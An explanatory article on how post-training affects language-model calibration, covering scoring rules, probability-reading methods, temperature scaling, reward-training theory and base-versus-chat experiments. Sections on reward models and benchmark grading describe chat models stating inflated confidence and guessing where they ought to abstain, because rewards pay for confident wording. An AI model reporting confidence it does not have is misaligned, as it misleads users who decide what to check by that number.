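# How post-training affects language-model calibration, and when to use base-model probabilities

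## Calibration, and how a probability is read from a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the claims it considers 70% likely are true. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then turn it into an assistant, the *chat model*, through further training called *post-training*. The base model is often well calibrated, and post-training often makes calibration worse.

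Someone with access to both a chat model and its base model may therefore have to choose between their probabilities. Suppose the chat model answers a question and writes that it is 95% sure, while the base model assigns the same answer a probability of 70%. A reader who checks every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong would act on the answer without checking it if they used the first number, but would check it if they used the second. To choose sensibly, the reader needs to know how each number was produced and how often each model has been right at that level of confidence.

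### From text prediction to an assistant

A base model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, its output layer computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises *e* to each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts it to put more probability on the token that came next. The resulting model continues text and does little else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says a base model "does not answer you". To get an answer, people usually write a few solved examples into the prompt and let the model continue the pattern.

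Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference training uses pairs of the model's own responses and a judgment of which one people liked better. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which requires less compute. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model family, a maths answer was rewarded if it matched the known solution, and code only if it passed all its tests.

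The order of post-training stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes another open model family, trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, whereas the reinforcement learning in *Apertus 1.5* started from supervised checkpoints. The term "chat model" therefore covers models trained in different ways, and a result about one stage may not hold for the next.

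### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p,$$

where $\hat Y$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right one and $\hat P$ the confidence. No finite set of answers can test this exactly, so researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. A *reliability diagram* plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

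$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The *Brier score* skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the claim was true and 0 if not. Take a forecaster with twenty claims, ten of them true:

| Probability given | Claims | True | Share true | Gap | Squared errors, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
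| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |

The ECE is (10/20) × 0.2 + (5/20) × 0.2 + 0 = 0.15. The Brier score is 4.70/20 = 0.235. These figures are uncertain because the samples are small. A forecaster whose 0.9 was exactly right would still see seven or fewer hits in ten about 7% of the time.

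A second forecaster, who gives 0.5 to every claim because half of such claims are true, has an ECE of zero. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, point out that a constant forecast at the average outcome is calibrated by definition. Such a forecast is also nearly useless, because it doesn't show which claims to doubt. Meteorologists have long separated calibration, which they call *reliability*, from *sharpness*, the tendency to forecast extreme values. The verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists the two separately and notes that a forecast of the climate average has no sharpness.

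The constant forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. The usual measure is AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a randomly drawn true claim got a higher probability than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half. Over the 100 such pairs in the table, the first forecaster scores 0.725. The constant forecaster scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and it puts the first forecaster slightly ahead, at 0.235 against 0.25. If the first forecaster had said 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 0.4 instead of 0.6, the ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.205, with the AUROC unchanged. A track record is enough to make that correction, but no relabelling of the constant forecasts would produce any discrimination.

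The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report a probability they didn't believe. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. Brier added the errors for rain and for no rain, whereas today's convention counts only the error for rain, which halves the scores to 0.095 and 0.21.

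In modern terms Brier's score is a *proper scoring rule*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution that the outcome really follows, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. (The outcome must not depend on the report.) For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected squared error is

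$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. The absolute error $|Y - q|$, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists beside it, fails the test. With $p = 0.7$, an honest report costs 0.42 on average and a report of 1 costs only 0.3, so exaggeration pays.

The *log score* is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and pretraining minimizes the same quantity, summed over tokens. It penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. In the table, the three false claims given a probability of 0.9 make up half of the first forecaster's total. That forecaster's average is 0.696, slightly worse than the constant forecaster's 0.693, so the log score reverses the Brier score's ranking of the two.

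ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used fifteen bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable. ECE alone also doesn't show whether a paper's best model is just giving the average accuracy as its confidence every time.

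### Four ways to read a probability

All these measures require a confidence, and we can read several from a language model. An example question from Kadavath and colleagues is "Who was the third president of the United States?"

The most direct way to read a probability from a language model is to take the *raw likelihood* it assigns to an answer. This is simplest when the prompt lists lettered options, because each answer is then a single token. Suppose the model assigns 0.18 to the letter for Adams, 0.63 to the letter for Jefferson and 0.09 to the letter for Monroe, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing by 0.90, the total for the three letters, gives Jefferson a probability of 0.70. Cruz and colleagues did this with two options and averaged over both orders, because language models tend to assign more probability to options in certain positions.

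When a question has no listed options, the likelihood of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" are different strings, so the probability of the same answer is divided among them. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) therefore describes likelihoods as uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, rather than uncertainty about the claim. Researchers often take the geometric mean over tokens to avoid penalizing long answers, but this does not combine the probabilities of different wordings.

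The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the prompt before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt, for five open chat models on four question sets. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as the scale of their scores. The effect was weaker but still present in the base versions of the same models. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral, and that anyone using the probability should measure it under the prompt in which it will be used.

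*P(True)* avoids the problem of different wordings by asking the model whether a proposed answer is true, however it is phrased. The prompt gives the question, a proposed answer ("Thomas Jefferson") and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability of the token for "True" is the confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated without solved examples in the prompt, typically lying near 50%, and that adding examples improved it. On short questions, showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

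A *stated probability* is one that the model writes out. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model the question and its own answer and asks for a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100. For Jefferson the reply might be 95. This method works through any interface that returns text, and stated probabilities are the kind ordinary users see. But the 95 is itself generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the likelihood of the answer. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the stated probability averaged only 0.056 higher for the reference answer than for a wrong answer taken from another model, and it was the same for both in 46% of pairs.

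The last method is to ask repeatedly and count. Kadavath and colleagues' illustration lists five attempts at the question: Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson, Washington. Jefferson leads with two out of five, or 0.4. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a second language model to sort long answers by meaning before counting, and call the share of the largest group the *semantic confidence*. It estimates

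$$\max_k \sum_{z \,:\, B(z)=k} p(z \mid x),$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the likelihood of answer string $z$ to question $x$ and $B$ assigns each string to a meaning. In other words, it is the raw likelihood with the different wordings added back together. The price is computation. With five samples the standard error on a share of 0.4 is about 0.22, and getting it down to 0.05 takes about a hundred.

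The same working model could therefore give 0.70, 0.95 or 0.40 for Jefferson, depending on how the probability is read. No single reading is always best. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for the answer's likelihood (lower is better). On multiplication and division, where only one answer is right, likelihood scored better, with 0.104 against 0.155 for stated confidence.

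The choice between 95% and 70% is complicated because the two numbers come from different methods as well as different models. The 95% is a probability stated by a chat model, and the 70% is a likelihood from a base model. The gap between them does not by itself show what post-training did. A fair test would use the same method for both models.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct a miscalibrated likelihood is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues brought into use for calibration. It divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. Suppose a chat model's logits for Jefferson, Adams and Monroe are 5, 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With $T = 2.5$, the logits become 2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. Accuracy doesn't change, because dividing by $T$ keeps the answers in the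 same order. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, as it does here, while a $T$ below 1 sharpens them.

One chooses the $T$ that gives the best log score on questions with known answers that were not used in training. Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way for one image classifier. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of an RLHF model on three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mainly made the model's probabilities too extreme and had done less to change their ranking.

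In the table of twenty claims, the forecaster was overconfident only at the high end of the scale, and a single temperature changes both ends. A temperature of about 2.6 turns 0.9 into the correct 0.7, but it also raises the 0.2, which was already right, to 0.37. ECE therefore falls from 0.15 to about 0.08 and no further.

### A missing fact and an open outcome

If a model asked to name the third US president puts 70% on Jefferson, the missing 30% reflects a gap in what it has learned. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, and more training or a search engine could close the gap. Uncertainty about a future coin toss is *aleatoric*, because no one can do better than 50%. A model that gives heads 95% has made an error even if the coin lands heads. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends that a model look things up or train further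 when uncertainty is epistemic and abstain when it is aleatoric. Abstaining suits an assistant facing an ambiguous question better than it suits a forecaster, who should report the 50%.

The boundary depends on the information available. Cruz and colleagues asked models whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000. The Census Bureau has the answer on file, but the ten features in the prompt, such as age and place of birth, don't determine it, because some people with identical features earn more than $50,000 and others don't.

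Standard calibration measures don't distinguish uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to chance, which can mislead when accuracy also changes. Suppose post-training raises a model's accuracy on exam questions from 70% to 90% and its confidence from 70% to 95%. The calibration gap is only five points, because accuracy rose by 20 points while confidence rose by 25. If the model became 95% confident about fair coin flips, the gap would be 45 points, because no training can raise its accuracy above 50%. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration, come from exam questions.

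## Theory: why pretraining produces calibration and reward training can undo it

Pretraining scores a base model on the probability it gives each next token, not on its confidence in whole answers. The usual explanation for why whole answers are still calibrated is that miscalibration worsens the log score. An overconfident model could predict text better by moving some probability to other continuations, and training tends to find such improvements. Reward training maximizes a different quantity, which overconfidence can increase.

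### Why log loss rewards calibration

Take a group of questions on which a model puts 70% on its leading answer, and suppose that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we count only whether the leading answer was right, the average log loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If the model put 60% on its leading answer, its average loss per question would fall by 0.023 to 0.673, even if it hadn't learned which of its answers are wrong.

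Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument for whole texts. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above some fixed threshold. Multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a number $s$, then rescale so that all probabilities again add up to one. Up to a constant, the expected loss becomes

$$L(s) = -p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)\bigr),$$

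where $p(A)$ is the share of training texts that fall in $A$ and $\hat p(A)$ is the total probability the model gives them. The slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. If the two differ, some other $s$ gives a lower loss.

The slope follows from algebra, but Kalai and colleagues only expect that training ends near a point where the slope is zero. They expect this for any class of models flexible enough to approximate the rescaling. The property is also weak, because it concerns a single threshold and a model that gave every text the same probability would have it too.

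### From tokens to meanings

People usually care whether an answer is right, regardless of how the model words it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore ask when a model trained on tokens will have calibrated semantic confidence, which is the share of its answers that agree in meaning with the most common answer. Their account has three steps, and they have fully proved only the first.

The first step is a theorem that restates calibration in terms of loss. A reweighting multiplies the probability of every string that gives the leading answer by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and then rescales, where $c$ is the model's semantic confidence on the question and $\tau$ is any function of $c$ with values between −1 and 1. For example, a reweighting could lower the confidence to 60% whenever it is 70%. By the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated on its leading answers exactly when no such reweighting lowers its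 expected loss.

The proof is short. Let $C$ be 1 if the leading answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a small reweighting, the expected loss changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - C)\bigr].$$

If answers given with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, a $\tau$ that is negative at 0.7 and zero elsewhere makes this rate negative, so the loss falls. If accuracy equals confidence at every level, the rate is zero for every $\tau$. Because log loss is convex in these log-weights, larger reweightings can't lower the loss either.

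Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a version for models that are nearly calibrated. It implies that a model with calibration error $\epsilon$ could reduce its log loss by at least $2\epsilon^2$ per question. For an error of 0.10, the possible reduction is at least 0.02, in line with the 0.023 above. For an error of 0.02, it may be as small as 0.0008, which suggests that pretraining exerts little pressure to remove small errors.

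The second step is to assume that, after pretraining, the model could not easily learn to reduce its loss further. This is weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible. Earlier theoretical work on neural networks partly supports the assumption, but nobody has proved it for language models.

The third step concerns what a language model can easily learn. The reweighting applies to whole answers, while the model chooses one token at a time. To carry it out, the model must multiply the probability of each next token by a factor proportional to

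$$1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the chance that a response continuing with that token will end up giving the leading answer. Going from 70% to 60% requires $e^{\tau} = 0.643$. Suppose the question is again who the third US president was, and the leading answer is Jefferson. The token "Jefferson" gets a factor of 0.643 and "Adams" a factor of 1. If the model begins with "The", as in "The third president was", and such sentences end with Jefferson 70% of the time, "The" gets a factor of 0.75.

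The model can therefore adjust its first token correctly only if it can already predict how likely it is to give each final answer. It doesn't need to predict which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make this adjustment if it had these predictions as inputs. It is still a conjecture that training would find such a circuit.

The theory also assumes that test questions resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, so they don't treat miscalibration there as evidence against the theory.

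### The test on base and chat models

The theory gives a clear reason to expect calibration from base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration from models trained on anything other than log loss, though it doesn't rule it out. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons at length before answering, because the model usually can't predict its final answer until the reasoning is done.

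Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition-level maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models). Every prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths questions only, with *chain-of-thought* (written reasoning before the answer).

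For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and compared the semantic confidence with whether the most common answer was right. They grouped most of the maths answers by simple text matching. In other cases, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model extracted the answers and judged which ones agreed. They measured calibration error with a smoothed form of ECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. Their calibration error was not correlated with accuracy. A small model may get most of SimpleQA wrong and still be calibrated, as long as its 50 answers to a question vary widely when it doesn't know the answer.

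Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. Their post-training differed, so comparing them all can't show which stage caused the miscalibration. A closer comparison used three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, minimizes log loss and DPO does not. However, this comparison covers only one lineage and doesn't cover reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

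Chain-of-thought caused miscalibration on the maths questions even in base models, which became underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 chains of reasoning end in 72 and the other 20 end in various other numbers, the semantic confidence in 72 is 0.6. But on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right. Chat models using chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory explains why calibration may fail in these cases, but not whether the models will be overconfident or underconfident.

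Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They trained a small add-on, a LoRA adapter, on base models of five sizes to give the final answer each model would have reached, without the intervening text. When the adapter could easily learn a model's distribution of answers, the model was also well calibrated. The adapter had more difficulty when models used chain-of-thought and when the smallest model answered in sentences. These results support the proposed mechanism, but all fifteen data points come from Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, and chain-of-thought changes more than how predictable the answer is.

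### What reward training optimizes

In RLHF, developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if the only objective is to maximize reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

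The effect on calibration is easiest to see with a reward of one point for a right answer. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, on which answer X is right 70% of the time and answer Y the other 30%. If the model gives X with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

The best choice is $q = 1$. Like the absolute error in the previous section, this score is linear in the probability, so exaggerating the probability improves the expected score.

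RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model $\pi_0$. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses $x$ from the trained model $\pi$. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

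where $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $r(x) = \beta\ln(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)) + \beta\ln Z$ into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues derive this result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps. DPO has no separate reward model and instead treats $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward. This expression comes from solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for $r$, apart from a constant.

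For two responses $a$ and $b$, the formula becomes

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}.$$

In other words, the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, is added to the log-odds. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A Bayesian update improves a forecast when the evidence bears on the question. A rater's preference for a confident tone is weak evidence about who was president, so updating on it can turn a calibrated prior into a miscalibrated posterior.

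The derivation is exact, but it describes the end point of an idealized training run. Real runs stop early and may never reach $\pi^*$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a report on the risks of predictive AI, notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping at a chosen KL distance. Also, $\pi_0$ has usually already had supervised fine-tuning, so any damage to calibration from that stage is present before reward training begins.

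### Sharpening and a fixed bonus

What happens to calibration at the optimum depends on the reward. One possibility is that the reward favours whatever the model already considered likely, so that $r(x) = \ln\pi_0(x)$. Then

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2/3$ the exponent is 2.5, which turns 70% into about 89%. A temperature of 2.5 reverses the change exactly if each answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. Kadavath and colleagues found the same temperature for their RLHF model, though the match doesn't show that the model's reward had this form.

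The reward could also give one answer a fixed bonus, however likely that answer is to be right. With a bonus of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies that answer's odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A starting probability of 70% becomes about 95%, and 30% becomes about 76%. A temperature of 3.36 brings the 95% back to 70%, but only lowers the 76% to 58%. No positive temperature could bring it back to 30%, because dividing logits by a positive number never moves a probability across 50%.

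| Starting probability | Sharpened (exponent 2.5) | Sharpened, then temperature 2.5 | With fixed bonus | With fixed bonus, then temperature 3.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 30% | 76% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 64% |
| 70% | 89% | 70% | 95% | 70% |

The middle row could be a coin toss. Sharpening leaves the probability of "heads" at 50%, while a bonus for "heads" raises it to 88%. Undoing the bonus means subtracting 2 from the log-odds of the favoured answer, which requires knowing which answer the reward favoured and by how much. If the bonus varies from question to question, subtracting the same amount every time won't work.

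Sharpening is harder to undo when answers are longer than one token, because the exponent applies to the probability of the whole string. If the base model gives 30% to each of two wordings of "Jefferson" and 40% to a single wording of "Adams", Jefferson leads by 60% to 40%. After sharpening with an exponent of 2.5, Adams leads by about 51% to 49%, because raising probabilities to a power puts an answer at a disadvantage when its probability is spread over several wordings. Raising each string's probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling would restore the original distribution, but temperature scaling applied token by token generally would not.

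### Reward models that favour confident wording

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a broad review, says that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models by adding a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. In part of the test, they compared two copies of the same response, one with a confidence between 7 and 10 and the other with a confidence between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number higher, whether people had originally preferred or rejected the response.

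Rewarding high stated confidence works like the fixed bonus above. If "Confidence: 9" gets a higher reward than "Confidence: 5" after the same answer, reward training raises the odds of writing 9 rather than 5 by the same factor for right and wrong answers. But this bonus affects the stated probability and needn't change how likely the model is to give the answer, so it doesn't explain well the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured by repeated sampling.

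Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies for RLHF with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO-M gives the reward model further training on responses with random confidence numbers, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining response as $\hat r$, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$. The reward is then

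$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, stating full confidence earns an extra point and stating zero costs one. Neither remedy requires anyone to label answers as right or wrong.

Here are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without written reasoning:

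| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| Ordinary PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

Both remedies cut ECE sharply, and scores on general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary PPO, but discrimination hardly improved. When this model answered directly, its AUROC after either remedy was between 0.49 and 0.61 across all six test sets, so its stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers to doubt. The formula for PPO-C may be part of the reason, because its adjustment is not a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so a model does best by stating 100% when it expects to score above average and 0% when it expects to score below average.

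Leng and colleagues' results for ordinary PPO are mixed, although they summarize it as making calibration worse. For the Llama model, ECE was lower after PPO than before it in nine of twelve comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answering directly, ECE rose in five of six comparisons, by at most 0.017. Accuracy explains part of this pattern. If the Llama model's calibration errors on CommonsenseQA were all overconfidence, its average stated confidence rose only from 92.6% to 93.7%, while its accuracy rose by more than four percentage points.

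The third row of the table is better evidence for the mechanism. In that run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence number, so the unmodified reward model could reward high numbers. The average stated confidence reached 99.7% by the same calculation, and it was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.511). When the Llama model answered directly, ECE was higher after PPO than before on five of the six test sets.

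Leng and colleagues extended the idea behind PPO-M to DPO. For a Mistral model answering directly, ECE fell from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA. It rose slightly on the science-question set SciQ, from 0.085 to 0.097. Other methods fine-tune for calibration directly or address *preference collapse*, in which preference training makes the model stop giving less favoured answers.

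### Grading that pays for guessing

Benchmarks create a similar incentive. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Abstaining scores zero, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

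Penalties for errors change this. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, a model with probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. To make 75% the threshold, a wrong answer must cost 3 points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. One, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. The paper also tests four frontier models from different companies on the same questions, with the scoring rule written into the prompt. The models abstained more often as the reward for abstaining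 rose. But under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each error, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

This shows that the four models were overconfident about when to answer. The experiment did not train models under different grading rules, so it doesn't show that benchmarks caused the overconfidence. The causal claim rests on the argument that developers choose data, methods and models based on benchmark scores.

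Guessing is also compatible with calibration. A model can give its best guess and say that it is 30% sure, and under right-or-wrong grading the stated 30% does not affect the grade. However, reinforcement learning with the same grading changes the probabilities with which the model samples its answers. In the earlier example of look-alike questions, X is right 70% of the time. With one point for a right answer and $\beta = 0.5$, the average rewards for X and Y are 0.7 and 0.3, so training adds 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to the log-odds of X. A model that had been calibrated at 70% would then give X about 84% of the time. Its semantic confidence would be too high even though the reward was accurate and had no bias towards confident wording.

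Some loss of calibration comes from making a model more truthful. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting with error-free training text, that a calibrated base model must produce falsehoods about facts that follow no learnable pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that a model can avoid such falsehoods by abstaining. A chat model that replies "I don't know" where the training text would have given a date no longer matches the distribution of that text, so it is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, though it can still be right about 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure.

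## Experiments on questions with known answers

Researchers often compare a base model with the chat model made from it on exam and trivia questions, because they can check the answers. In most of these comparisons, post-training raised accuracy slightly and confidence much more. The size of the effect varies widely between models and depends on how researchers read the probabilities.

### The early record

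Kadavath and colleagues made one of the first comparisons, as a side experiment in a study of base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options by letter. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. It got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. They also tested an assistant they had trained from the same base models with RLHF. It looked badly miscalibrated, but the temperature of 2.5 mentioned earlier largely corrected this on three question sets. The researchers cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that a temperature can't correct.

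OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 in 2023, using part of MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. The reported ECE is 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. Both figures cover the confidence in all four options, which tends to make them smaller than figures for the leading answer alone. For example, if a model gives its leading answer 95% and is right 80% of the time, its confidence in that answer is 15 points too high. Its confidence in each of the other three options is about 5 points too low, so the average gap over all four is 7.5 points.

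The plots compare only one pair of models, so they can't show which part of post-training raised the error. Post-training also had benefits, such as greatly improving GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA.

### Separating the training from the chat template

People normally prompt a chat model through a *chat template*, which marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Base models usually get plain text, so comparing the two in their usual formats changes both the training and the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated these effects for six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. They gave MMLU questions to the base model in plain text, and to the chat model both in the same plain text and in its template. They measured confidence as the probability of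 the answer's letter.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat with template | ECE, base | ECE, chat in plain text | ECE, chat with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
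| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

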